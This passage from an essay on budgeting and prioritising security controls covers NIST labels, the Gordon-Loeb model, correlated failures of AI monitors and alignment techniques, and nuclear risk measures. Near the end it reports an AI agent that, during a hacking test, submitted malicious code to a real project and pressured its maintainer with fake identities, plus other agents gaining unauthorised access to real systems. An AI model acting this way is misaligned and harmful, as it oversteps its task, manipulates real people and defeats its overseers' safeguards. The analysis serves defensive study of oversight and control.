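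The exception is expected, given the limit on the ratio rule's errors. The 60 per cent figure is the low end of Cox's results, so ranking by size of risk reduction does not typically waste 40 per cent of a budget. The loss depends heavily on how much costs vary. If every control cost about the same, ranking by risk reduction and by risk reduction per dollar would give nearly the same list.

The simulations applied numerical formulas to artificial risks, whereas NIST's labels are expert judgements on a three-level scale. The labels could do worse than the formulas because they contain less detail, or better because an expert may consider how much an outcome would help as well as how large the threat is. In either case, the labels still don't account for costs.

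In *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, Cox (2009) raised a further objection that applies even when costs are known. Buying from the top of a list fails to maximise the benefit when the controls' effects are uncertain and tend to be good or bad together. Suppose a company can buy either two monitors that use the same detection method, and so work or fail together, or one monitor and a backup system that works or fails independently of it. Each item has a 50 per cent chance of removing $20 million of expected harm and otherwise removes nothing. Both plans remove $20 million on average, but the chance of removing nothing is 50 per cent with the two monitors and 25 per cent with the mixed plan.

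A company that could go bankrupt after one bad year has good reason to prefer the mixed plan. A ranking that scores each item separately can't show the difference. But for a team that cares only about average harm, the two plans are equally good, so this objection applies to fewer teams than the one about cost.

### Finishing the 1s before starting the 2s

A team can often buy part of a control, though the discussion so far has treated each one as all or nothing. The first part may bring most of the benefit. For example, a company that starts logging its AI agents' actions would probably begin with the agents that can change customer records and leave the one that books meeting rooms until last.

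The quantity to compare is then marginal risk reduction, the fall in expected harm from the next unit of spending on a control, given the controls already in place. These invented figures show it for logging, which is labeled 1 under Secure, and backups, which are labeled 2.

| Spending | Harm removed by logging | Harm removed by backups |
|---|---|---|
| First $20,000 | $200,000 | $120,000 |
| Second $20,000 | $40,000 | $30,000 |
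| Third $20,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |

A team with $60,000 removes $250,000 of harm if it finishes logging before it starts on backups. It removes $360,000 if it spends $40,000 on logging and the rest on backups, because the last $20,000 removes twelve times as much harm when spent on backups. The first step of logging is still the best purchase in the table and deserves its higher label.

When returns fall steadily like this and each step costs the same, a team can find the best plan by always buying the most valuable remaining step. This usually leaves several controls partly finished. NIST's draft instead places the level 2 outcomes after the level 1 outcomes, which implies finishing level 1 first. It is also hard to know when some outcomes are finished, since staff training, for example, has no natural end.

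Some controls should be finished before money goes to others. If a company puts a strong login on nine of the ten routes into its model's administrative controls, attackers may use the tenth. Most of the reduction in harm would then come from the last tenth of the spending. An engineer who knows the system can usually tell this case from the logging example, but the priority label doesn't show the difference.

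### The Gordon and Loeb model

Diminishing returns are also central to the best-known economic model of security spending. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend to protect one set of information, such as a customer list. The model uses these quantities:

- v, the vulnerability: the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra.
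- L, the potential loss: the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage from a successful one.
- z, the extra spending on security.
- S(z, v), the probability that an attack succeeds after that spending.

Without extra spending, the expected loss is vL. Spending z lowers it to S(z, v)L, so the net benefit is

[v − S(z, v)]L − z.

The firm should keep spending until the last dollar saves one dollar of expected loss. The best amount z* therefore satisfies −S_z(z*, v)L = 1, where S_z is the rate at which the probability of a successful attack changes with spending. If the first dollar would save less than a dollar, the best amount is zero.

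Gordon and Loeb assume that perfectly secure information stays secure whatever the firm spends, and that an attack succeeds with probability v if the firm spends nothing. They also assume that each further dollar reduces this probability by less than the dollar before, and that enough money can bring it close to zero. In their model, the firm faces a single threat over a single period and cares only about the average result. It can change how vulnerable it is, but not how often attackers try or how much damage they do.

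These assumptions leave open how fast protection improves with spending, and the answer to that determines which information deserves the money. Gordon and Loeb worked through two families of functions:

- **Proportional protection:** S(z, v) = v / (αz + 1)^β. A given amount of spending cuts the probability of success by the same proportion, however vulnerable the information is.
- **Protection that fails at high vulnerability:** S(z, v) = v^(αz + 1). Spending achieves very little when v is close to 1.

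α and β measure how productive the spending is. Gordon and Loeb's example sets α at 0.00001 and L at $400,000. With β = 1, spending $100,000 halves the probability under proportional protection. In the other family, the same spending squares the probability, which lowers 0.5 to 0.25 but 0.8 only to 0.64. The best amounts to spend are as follows.

| Vulnerability | Expected loss with no spending | Best spending, proportional protection | Best spending, protection that fails at high vulnerability |
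|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $40,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.2 | $80,000 | $0 | $16,000 |
| 0.4 | $160,000 | $26,000 | $42,000 |
| 0.5 | $200,000 | $41,000 | $47,000 |
| 0.6 | $240,000 | $55,000 | $40,000 |
| 0.8 | $320,000 | $79,000 | $0 |

The information in the bottom row has the largest expected loss, so a ranking by risk would put it first. It should get the most money if protection is proportional, but none in the other family, because there the first dollar would save only about 71 cents.

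Gordon and Loeb give the real-world example of a firm trying to sell a division. So many people know about the sale that preventing a leak may cost more than it saves. An AI agent that reads emails from strangers might be in a similar position if hidden instructions in those emails could nearly always take control of it. Instead of accepting the risk, the company could limit what the agent can do, which reduces the damage, or not deploy it. Their model leaves out both options because it holds the damage fixed.

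Gordon and Loeb proved that the best level of spending need not rise with vulnerability. They did not test which family describes real firms, so their result doesn't show that the best level usually falls as vulnerability rises. A priority label based on how exposed a system is, or even on how much harm to expect from it, is therefore not enough to decide where the next dollar should go.

The model is better known for the result that, in both families, the best amount to spend is always less than 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss. Maryland Smith Research's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026) reports that Gordon, Loeb and their colleague Lei Zhou now recommend this limit as a general guide for budgets in the face of AI-driven attacks.

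The 37 per cent figure should not be a strict cap. A control with a fixed price of $90,000 that eliminates an expected loss of $100,000 is worth buying if nothing cheaper would do, and the original proof excludes such all-or-nothing purchases. In *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction*, Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues extended the model to include security assets that wear out over time, and found that a higher level of protection was efficient. Gordon and Loeb also excluded catastrophic losses, for which they thought it unrealistic to assume that a firm cares only about the average loss. The figure is therefore a poor guide to a tail risk such as the theft of a leading model's weights, especially because much of the harm might fall on people outside the firm.

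### What NIST tells organisations to do about cost

In fairness to NIST, it never told organisations to spend in label order without thinking. Megas and colleagues let organisations change the labels, and NIST's later essay gives reasons for doing so that include available resources, the maturity of an organisation's security programme and the regulations in its sector. A team that moved B and C to the top because they were cheap would be using the profile as intended.

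The NIST Cybersecurity Framework has long encouraged organisations to weigh costs against benefits. In *Integrating cost–benefit analysis into the NIST Cybersecurity Framework via the Gordon–Loeb Model*, Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2020) cite a passage in the 2018 version about prioritising investments to get the most from each dollar. That version also encouraged organisations to move to a more rigorous tier of risk management when a cost-benefit analysis supported it. However, Gordon and colleagues found no guidance on how to carry out the analysis, so they proposed their own model.

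The reply is a good defence of NIST, but it helps less with deciding which controls to fund. To adjust a label for cost, a team has to know roughly what the control costs and how much harm it would prevent. A team that knows both for every control can compare plans directly and doesn't need the label.

Labels might still save work by narrowing the list, since estimating costs and benefits for the 23 outcomes labelled 1 under Secure takes much less time than for all 106. In the four-control example, though, this shortcut would leave only A on the list. A sensible compromise would be to examine the 1s and anything cheap that the organisation lacks, whatever its label. Before approving an expensive 1, a manager could ask what else the same money would buy.

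### Data on what AI safeguards cost and achieve

A team that wants to compare controls by harm removed per dollar needs several estimates for each one:

- its full cost, including staff time, maintenance and any useful work it blocks;
- how often the harm would occur without it, and how bad it would be;
- the share of that harm it would prevent, given the controls already in place;
- how much of the benefit a partial version would bring.

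Cost is usually the easiest to estimate, since suppliers give quotes and managers can count staff hours. According to Maryland Smith Research, budgets are still hard to set, partly because the probability of a breach is extremely uncertain, catastrophic losses and the productivity of security spending are hard to measure, and the savings from prevented attacks are invisible.

Developers can measure part of an AI safeguard's effect directly. For example, they can run the same attacks against a chatbot with and without a filter and count how many succeed. They can also record how much computing the filter uses and how many harmless requests it refuses. But these tests can't measure how often real attackers will try, or how much damage they would do at a particular company.

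Suppose a filter costs $60,000 a year and cuts the success rate of attacks in tests from 40 per cent to 5 per cent, and a successful attack does $30,000 of harm. The filter prevents $10,500 of expected harm per attempted attack. That comes to $210,000 a year if the company faces 20 attempts, but only $21,000 if it faces two. Real attackers may also adapt to the filter in ways that the tests did not cover.

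The company can decide without a precise forecast. The filter pays for itself if there are at least six attempts a year. If the best alternative use of the money would remove $3 of harm per dollar, it would take about 17 attempts a year for the filter to match that. A company that has run a similar chatbot for a year may be able to tell from its records whether to expect that many.

Estimates also don't have to be perfect for the comparison to be useful. In the four-control example, buying B, C and D is better unless A removes more than 48 units of harm, so underestimating A by a fifth would lead to the wrong choice. But if A really removed 50 units, buying B, C and D instead would remove only 2 fewer. Small errors are most likely to change the choice when the plans are nearly equal, and that is when the wrong choice does the least damage.

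The probability of a rare catastrophe is much harder to estimate, because there may be no records at all. In the earlier example of a $1 billion theft of model weights, the yearly chance might be one in a thousand or one in ten thousand. A control that costs $200,000 a year and halves that chance would prevent $500,000 of expected harm a year in the first case, but only $50,000 in the second. When nobody can tell which probability is closer to the truth, the calculation may be no more accurate than an expert's label. It still lets other people see and dispute the assumption behind the decision.

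## Controls that depend on one another or fail together

Controls affect one another, so a team can't always find their combined benefit by adding up their separate benefits, as the budget comparisons so far mostly did. A control may provide no benefit until another is in place, or add very little once another is.

Write R(S), as before, for the expected harm that remains with a set of controls S. The value of adding control i is then

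Δᵢ(S) = R(S) − R(S with i added).

This value depends on S. A single label for control i makes sense if the control's value is about the same whatever else an organisation has in place, or if every organisation using the label starts with much the same controls. Neither condition is likely to hold for a list that NIST wrote for organisations as different as restaurants and power companies.

### Prerequisites and substitutes

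Suppose a company's AI agent handles customer accounts, and a monitor reads the agent's logs and alerts staff when something looks wrong. These invented figures show what the two controls achieve.

| Controls in place | Harm removed per year |
|---|---|
| Logs only | $20,000 |
| Monitor only | $0 |
| Both | $200,000 |

Even without a monitor, logs help staff work out afterwards what the agent did. The monitor works by reading the logs, so it is useless without them. Logs are therefore worth $20,000 to a company that will never have a monitor and $200,000 to one that already has a monitor but no logs. The monitor is worth $180,000 to a company that has logs and nothing to one that doesn't.

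The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a method in 1953 that can divide the joint benefit into a single value for each control. It averages what each control adds over every order in which the company could install them. This gives the logs $110,000 and the monitor $90,000. The values add up to the joint benefit, but neither is the benefit of any purchase the company could make. A team with money for only one control might choose the monitor because of its $90,000 value, but it would get no benefit without the logs.

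A labelling scheme can handle simple prerequisites by never giving a control a higher priority than anything it needs. NIST's draft does this for logs, which have a 1 in all three columns, and the fourth level that NIST considered would have marked prerequisites more explicitly. Chains of prerequisites are harder to label. The monitor needs the logs, and the logs are much more useful if each agent has its own credentials, so a scheme that showed the whole order would need a new level for each link. A prerequisite also deserves its high label only if the organisation goes on to adopt the controls it supports. It would be simpler to list, beside each control, the other controls it needs.

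Substitutes cause the opposite problem. Suppose an agent's mistaken or fraudulent refunds cost the company $100,000 a year. Requiring staff to approve large refunds would prevent $80,000 of this loss, and so would a hard limit on the size of refund the agent can issue. Together they would prevent only $84,000, because they stop mostly the same refunds. An expert assessing either control alone could reasonably rate it level 1. A team that bought both for that reason would prevent only $4,000 more in losses with the second, when a level 2 control at the same price might have prevented $30,000.

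If controls overlap but none depends on another, a team can avoid most of this waste by re-estimating the remaining benefits after each purchase. *An Analysis of Approximations for Maximizing Submodular Set Functions* (Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher, 1978) proves a result that covers this case. If all the controls cost the same, and each adds no more benefit when more of the others are in place, always buying the most valuable remaining control achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best reduction the budget allows. The result is usually closer to the best.

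The guarantee does not hold when one control is a prerequisite for another. Suppose a team can buy two controls from a list of four: the logs, the monitor and two unrelated controls worth $30,000 each. It would pass over the logs, which are worth only $20,000 at first, and get $60,000 of benefit from the unrelated controls instead of $200,000 from the logs and the monitor. To avoid this, the team has to consider the logs and the monitor as a package.

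### Two monitors with the same blind spot

Overlapping controls can still be worth having, since one may catch what the other misses. How often that happens depends on why each control misses things.

Suppose two monitors watch an AI agent, and each misses 10 per cent of incidents. If the misses are independent, 1 per cent of incidents (0.1 × 0.1) get past both. But if the monitors read the same log, and the log omits some of the agent's actions, both would miss any incident that involved those actions. This is a common-cause failure, in which several controls fail at once for the same reason.

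Engineers often estimate its effect with the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming developed for nuclear safety systems in the 1970s. Let Q be the probability that one monitor misses an incident, and let β be the share of those misses that have a cause common to both monitors. The common cause then accounts for βQ, and each monitor has separate misses of (1 − β)Q. The probability that both miss an incident is approximately

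βQ + [(1 − β)Q]².

If a fifth of each monitor's misses come from a shared cause, β is 0.2 and both monitors miss 0.02 + 0.08² = 0.0264, or about 2.6 per cent, of incidents. That is more than two and a half times the rate for independent monitors, even though four-fifths of each monitor's misses are unrelated to the other's. The shared cause accounts for about three-quarters of the incidents that escape both monitors.

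The best next purchase depends much more on this shared cause than on how well each monitor performs alone. In the table, a third monitor "of the same kind" also misses 10 per cent of incidents and is vulnerable to the same cause.

| Change | Incidents that every monitor misses |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.6% |
| Halve each monitor's separate misses, from 8% to 4% | 2.2% |
| Add a third monitor of the same kind | 2.1% |
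| Halve the shared misses, from 2% to 1% | 1.6% |
| Add an unrelated monitor that misses 30% | 0.8% |

Halving the shared misses prevents more harm than halving the separate misses. A reviewer who rated each monitor on its own would still prefer to halve the separate misses, because that lowers each monitor's miss rate from 10 to 6 per cent, while halving the shared misses lowers it only to 9 per cent. The unrelated monitor is the best addition, because the other monitors catch most of the incidents it misses. The same reviewer would rate it worst, because it misses three times as many incidents as the others.

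These results depend on β, which is hard to know in advance. Nuclear engineers can draw on decades of records of failed pumps and valves, and often start from a β of around 0.1 when they lack better data. A company with two AI monitors could give both the same thousand test incidents and count how many both miss. About 10 shared misses would suggest that the misses are independent, while about 26 would suggest a β of 0.2.

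The models that Jafarikhah and colleagues asked to rate software flaws often made the same mistakes, which is some reason to expect a substantial β when both monitors are language models. Rating flaws is a different task from watching an agent, though, so β for monitors could be higher or lower. A test also finds only the shared causes that its designers thought to include. For example, if every test incident is fully logged, the test cannot show what happens when the log is incomplete.

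Shared causes can be organisational too. One administrator's account might be able to switch off both monitors, or one budget cut might remove the staff who read the alerts from each.

### Attackers who take the easiest route

An attacker, unlike an accident, may adapt to a company's defences. Suppose someone wants to steal customer records that a company's AI agent can read. The attacker can try to trick the agent or use a stolen staff password, and will make one attempt this year by whichever route is more likely to work. A theft would do $1 million of harm.

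| Defences | Chance through the agent | Chance through a staff login | Attacker's choice | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 20% | 50% | Login | $500,000 |
| Stronger agent | 5% | 50% | Login | $500,000 |
| Stronger login | 20% | 10% | Agent | $200,000 |
| Both | 5% | 10% | Login | $100,000 |

Strengthening the agent removes no harm at first, because the attacker was going to use the login anyway. An analyst who assumed the attacker was equally likely to choose either route would have estimated that this control removes $75,000 of harm. Strengthening the login removes $300,000, which is less than it would remove if the attacker didn't switch to the agent. Once the login is stronger, strengthening the agent removes another $100,000.

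The expected harm in this example is

h × max(p₁, p₂),

where h is the harm from a theft, and p₁ and p₂ are the chances of success through each route. Only the weakest route matters. Controls that an attacker must get past one after another on the same route work differently, because there each one multiplies the chance of success by a fraction. A security team therefore needs to know where a control sits before it can estimate what the control is worth.

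An attacker can exploit a familiar weakness, such as the weak passwords reported in the attack GAO described, as effectively as a new one. Priority labels that mostly reflect what AI has changed can therefore direct money away from fixing the weakness that is easiest to exploit.

*Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006) studies this kind of choice for physical targets instead of computers, with examples that include the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve and an electricity transmission system. In its model, a defender chooses what to protect, then an attacker sees the result and does as much damage as possible. The defender compares whole plans by the worst attack each one still allows, instead of ranking the components by importance and protecting them in that order.

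*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) models a defender who doesn't know which targets an attacker values most. Protecting one location makes an attack on the others more likely, so the value of protecting any one location depends on how well the others are protected. The best plan can leave a location undefended, and the defender does better when the attacker can see the defences than when they are secret.

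These models may overestimate attackers' ability to find and use the weakest route. Some attackers know only one technique, and others use automated tools that try the same trick on thousands of companies. Strengthening the agent would help against these attackers even if the login were weaker. Attackers can also give up or choose another company when every route is difficult, which makes a complete plan worth more to the company than the table shows. A team that expects some attackers to switch routes and others not to would give the agent's defences some value from the start, but less than if no attackers switched.

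### Two measures of importance from nuclear engineering

A nuclear power plant has thousands of components, many of which exist to back up others. To work out how much each one matters, engineers build a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of the combinations of failures that could damage the reactor core and how often each is likely to occur. They then calculate the risk three times: R with everything as it is, R₀ if a particular component never failed, and R₁ if it had definitely failed. Two measures of importance follow:

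- **Fussell-Vesely importance** is (R − R₀) / R, the share of the risk that involves the component's failure.
- **Risk achievement worth** is R₁ / R, the number of times larger the risk would be if the component were lost.

A company could apply the same measures to AI controls. Suppose its agents attempt a dangerous action ten times a year. Staff approval fails to stop one attempt in ten, and an automatic cutoff behind it fails one time in a thousand. If the two controls fail independently, the company can expect 10 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.001 serious incidents a year from its agents. The company also runs a chatbot that receives five dangerous requests a year, and its filter misses 5 per cent of them, which adds 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 serious incidents a year. The total is 0.251 a year.

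| Control | Chance of failing | Fussell-Vesely importance | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot filter | 5% | 99.6% | 19.9 |
| Automatic cutoff | 0.1% | 0.4% | 5.0 |
| Staff approval | 10% | 0.4% | 1.04 |

Making the cutoff perfect would remove only 0.4 per cent of the risk, because it hardly ever fails, so it ranks low on that measure. It ranks high on the other because losing it would leave the company dependent on staff approval alone, which would raise the risk fivefold.

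The two measures are linked. If p is the component's chance of failing, and the rest of the model stays the same,

risk achievement worth = 1 + Fussell-Vesely importance × (1 − p) / p.

When p is very small, the last fraction is very large, so a component that contributes almost nothing to today's risk can still be essential.

A manager needs the Fussell-Vesely figure to decide whether improving a control could achieve much, and the risk achievement worth to decide whether stopping its maintenance would be safe. The manager cannot make both decisions from a single priority label for the cutoff. The company may pay to upgrade the cutoff if the label is High, even though the cutoff already works 999 times in a thousand, or cancel its maintenance if the label is Low.

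Both measures change one component at a time, so they can understate the importance of a group of components. Staff approval scores low on both because the cutoff is its backup. If the company lost both the approval step and the cutoff, it would have about ten serious incidents a year from its agents, and the total risk would be roughly 41 times as high.

### How US nuclear plants sort their components

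US regulators use these measures to decide how much care a component needs. Under older rules, plant owners had to meet strict requirements for every "safety-related" component, meaning one that the plant's design relies on in certain assumed accidents. In 2004 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted 10 CFR 50.69, a voluntary alternative that also considers how much the component's function matters to risk. It sorts components into four risk-informed safety classes (RISC).

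| | Safety-significant | Low safety significance |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-related | RISC-1 | RISC-3 |
| Not safety-related | RISC-2 | RISC-4 |

Owners can relax some special requirements, such as certain quality assurance rules, for RISC-3 components, but they must still have reasonable confidence that those components will work when needed. RISC-2 contains components that matter to risk but that the older rules largely overlooked.

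The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, explains how to do the sorting in NEI 00-04, its *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005). When engineers use the risk model, they initially treat a component as safety-significant if it passes any one of three thresholds:

- Its Fussell-Vesely importance, added up over the ways it can fail, is above 0.005.
- Its risk achievement worth is above 2.
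- The risk achievement worth of a common-cause failure that includes it is above 20.

By these thresholds, the chatbot filter in the earlier example would be safety-significant on both measures. The automatic cutoff would qualify only on risk achievement worth, because its Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.004 is just under the limit. Staff approval would not qualify on either measure. The threshold for common-cause failures is higher because such a failure removes several components at once and so raises the risk by more.

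Engineers repeat the model's calculation with the probabilities of human error and common-cause failure set high and then low, and move a component up if either change makes it significant. They also consider hazards such as fires and earthquakes, and check that the plant still has enough layers of defence. A panel of experts from the plant reviews the results before they become final.

Under the guideline, analysts then test all the low-ranked components in the model together by raising their failure probabilities at the same time, usually by a factor of three to five. They recalculate how often the core would be damaged and how often a large early release of radioactive material would follow. If an accident requires two low-ranked components to fail independently, tripling both probabilities makes it nine times as likely, which testing one component at a time could not show.

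The resulting increase in risk must be small. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's general guidelines treat an increase in core damage frequency of less than one in a million per reactor per year as very small. They can allow an increase of up to one in 100,000 if the plant's total risk is low enough. The Nuclear Energy Institute considers it extremely unlikely that a whole group would get this much worse, because staff would notice the extra failures and act before that happened. The test is meant to be pessimistic, but it can include only the connections between components that the model already contains.

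Owners must also review the classification at least once every two refuelling outages, which usually means every three or four years. A change to the plant can make a previously unimportant backup essential.

This is good evidence that coarse labels can be reasonable. Nuclear plants sort components into only two levels of risk significance, fewer than NIST's three. However, they derive the levels from a model of the particular plant, account for interactions, and then test the low-ranked group as a whole. NIST's draft gives every organisation the same labels and has no comparable test.

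An AI company could not copy the method exactly. Engineers know how a reactor's parts fit together and have long records of how often they fail, whereas an AI developer may replace its model several times in a year. But a team could still run the final test with rough figures. Before approving a plan, it could assume that every control it plans to neglect will fail three times as often, and estimate the combined effect.

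That test would be particularly useful for the 50 outcomes at level 3 under Secure, such as authentication and software updates. Doing one of these badly might not cause a company much harm, because an attacker who exploited it would still have to get past the others. But a team that funded only level 1 outcomes would neglect all 50 at once.

### Whether alignment techniques fail together

The same problem arises in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Many developers plan to use several techniques because they accept that no single one is reliable enough, an approach known as defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates why it matters whether the techniques fail independently. If ten techniques each have a 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion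 when their failures are independent, but one in ten when they are perfectly correlated, which is no better than using a single technique.

They went on to compare seven techniques against seven conditions that could make a technique fail:

1. Developers are unwilling or unable to accept the cost of safety, including any loss of performance.
2. AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
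3. Early in its development, a model starts pretending to share its developers' goals.
4. AI systems collude with one another.
5. Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
6. Judging whether a task has been done well is not much easier than doing it.
7. A model applies its alignment training in dangerous ways in new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
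|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Trains a model on people's judgements of its answers | 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | Uses another AI's judgements, based on written principles | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| Debate | Has two AIs argue before a human judge | 2, 4, 5, 6, 7; 1 unclear |
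| Representation engineering | Finds and changes patterns inside a model linked to concepts such as honesty | 3, 7 |
| Scientist AI | Builds a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1; 2 and 4 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | Has a person divide hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the results | 1, 7 |

The first three techniques in the table are the easiest to add to current training methods, and they share five conditions. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six, so a developer who already used one would cover no new condition by adding the other, however well each worked on its own. Debate and representation engineering share only condition 7, so Dung and Mai find the pair promising. They also note that nobody had yet shown debate working as part of a highly capable general-purpose system.

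Their advice on research funding follows the same reasoning as the unrelated-monitor example. A technique that fails more often can deserve priority over a more reliable one if it fails under different conditions. Scientist AI and iterated amplification look attractive by this standard, but developers may refuse to use them because of their cost.

Dung and Mai describe their theoretical analysis as exploratory. The table records whether a condition could defeat a technique, but not how likely the condition is or whether two techniques would fail on the same occasions if it arose. Two techniques with identical entries could therefore still catch many of each other's failures. Some entries are also uncertain. The paper's summary table lists iterated amplification as unaffected by conditions 3 and 4, but Dung and Mai suggest in the discussion that it may be prone to both.

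Condition 7 is the most widely shared weakness, affecting every technique except Scientist AI. Researchers had a chance to study a possible case of it in 2026, after a security test went wrong.

### A test with two protections switched off

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how well AI agents could solve hacking challenges on a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, published that August, agents went beyond the task in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

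Two protections were absent because the institute had given the agents access to the open internet, partly so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms both points and adds that open internet access was standard in the institute's cyber testing at the time.

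The institute deliberately removed both the network restrictions and the classifiers, for much the same reason, to find out what the models could do at their most capable. Multiplying their failure rates to estimate the risk would therefore have given a small and meaningless number.

The incident can't show how much harm either protection would have prevented, because the published results don't compare runs in which only one was missing. Network restrictions would probably have been enough, since an agent with no route to the internet could not have contacted the maintainer. The classifiers might also have stopped the attempt. If so, the two were substitutes, and either could have seemed dispensable until the other was removed. A priority label for network restrictions could therefore be right for an ordinary customer, whose model has its classifiers on, but much too low for a laboratory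 that tests models with them off.

The restrictions also became more valuable as the models improved. UK AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

Several other things contributed to the incident. The institute had no dedicated live monitoring of the tests, and its general security monitoring detected the activity only afterwards. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear to the agent to be unsolvable within the permitted limits. Nobody had specifically told the agents not to use the internet in this way. UK AISI concludes that in several cases the margin between success and failure was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

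With the other two protections gone, much depended on the model's own alignment. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined why that alignment failed. They recreated the incident in a simulation, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and either let the model continue or asked it about the situation. When asked, Mythos 5 usually answered, given enough evidence, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but it still attacked when left to continue with the same evidence.

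This may be an example of condition 7. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they lacked the training details needed to confirm this. A developer that checked a model's alignment with direct questions could therefore overestimate how much protection that alignment provides.

Six of the seven models in this experiment, including models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they had said that doing so would cause real harm. This gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of the gap in three models, all from Anthropic.

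These results suggest that using models from different developers could do less to make a company's protections independent than the company expects, but they don't show that it would be useless. In a separate evaluation of eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task in 60 per cent of runs, while two other models never did. To estimate β for a pair of models, researchers would also need to know how often both failed in the same scenario. Some of the newer models were more likely to recognise that they were in an alignment test, so their low rates may not reflect how they would behave in ordinary use.

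Alignment and monitoring can also fail from the same cause, because a model's faulty justification for an action may also mislead a monitor that relies on the model's reasoning.

Four other incidents show how a single mistake can remove protection across many tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations built by the same partner. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests. They had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected them to the open internet. That mistake removed the barrier around the models and gave them a false reason to think that their targets weren't real, so it may also have weakened their caution. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts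 and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

One remedy is to make each protection work even if the others fail. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) applies this principle to test environments, which must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. By October, the institute had tightened its control of internet access, introduced monitoring during tests and changed its test design, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

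Safety controls could fail together if one person could switch them all off for the same test. A laboratory could reduce that risk by linking its controls, for example by requiring tighter network restrictions whenever a tester turns off the classifiers. Separate priority labels for the two controls would not convey this requirement.

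## Software vulnerability ratings compared with actual attacks

Organisations can rarely check whether following a priority label led them to spend money in the right place, because nobody can record harm that didn't happen. Software security is a partial exception, because security teams have long used severity ratings to decide which flaws to fix first, and researchers can compare those ratings with records of which flaws attackers later used. The data cover hundreds of thousands of flaws, mostly in ordinary software, so they test the general practice of working from labels but are not direct evidence about AI safeguards.

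### From eight answers to a deadline

Most of the ratings come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and raters using it often score the same flaw differently. Five of its eight questions are about the attack: whether it works over a network, how complex it is, whether the attacker needs an account, whether the victim must do something, and whether the damage can spread beyond the flawed component. The other three cover harm to the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data.

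Each answer has a fixed number. In version 3.1, when the damage stays within the flawed component, the main formulas are

exploitability = 8.22 × network × complexity × account × victim

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − secrecy)(1 − accuracy)(1 − availability)]

The score is the sum of exploitability and impact, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. If anyone on the internet can easily exploit a flaw to take full control of the affected system, without an account or any help from the victim, the exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. Each of the three kinds of harm counts as 0.56, which gives an impact of 5.87. The total is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8.

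Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or more Critical. The formulas have no term for how many computers run the software or whether any attacker is interested in it.

Regulators nonetheless tied repairs to the scores. In 2019, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees security at civilian federal agencies, issued Binding Operational Directive 19-02. It gave those agencies 15 days to fix a Critical flaw on an internet-facing system and 30 days to fix a High one. A score of 9.0 instead of 8.9 could therefore halve the deadline. The payment card industry's security standard has used a threshold of 4 for merchants' systems.

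### Effort, coverage and efficiency

Three shares describe how well a rule for choosing repairs performs:

- **Effort** is the share of all flaws that the rule tells a team to fix.
- **Coverage** is the share of exploited flaws that the team fixes.
- **Efficiency** is the share of the team's fixes that go to exploited flaws.

Suppose a company has 1,000 flaws and attackers will exploit 50 of them. A rule selects 200 flaws, including 30 of the 50. Its effort is 20 per cent (200 of 1,000), its coverage is 60 per cent (30 of 50) and its efficiency is 15 per cent (30 of 200).

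Choosing 200 flaws at random would catch about 10 of the 50 that attackers exploit. The expected coverage of random choice always equals its effort (here 20 per cent), and its expected efficiency equals the share of all flaws that attackers exploit (here 5 per cent). The example rule therefore does three times as well as random choice on both measures. High coverage means little without this comparison, because a team could reach 100 per cent by fixing every flaw.

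### Is fixing by score better than chance?

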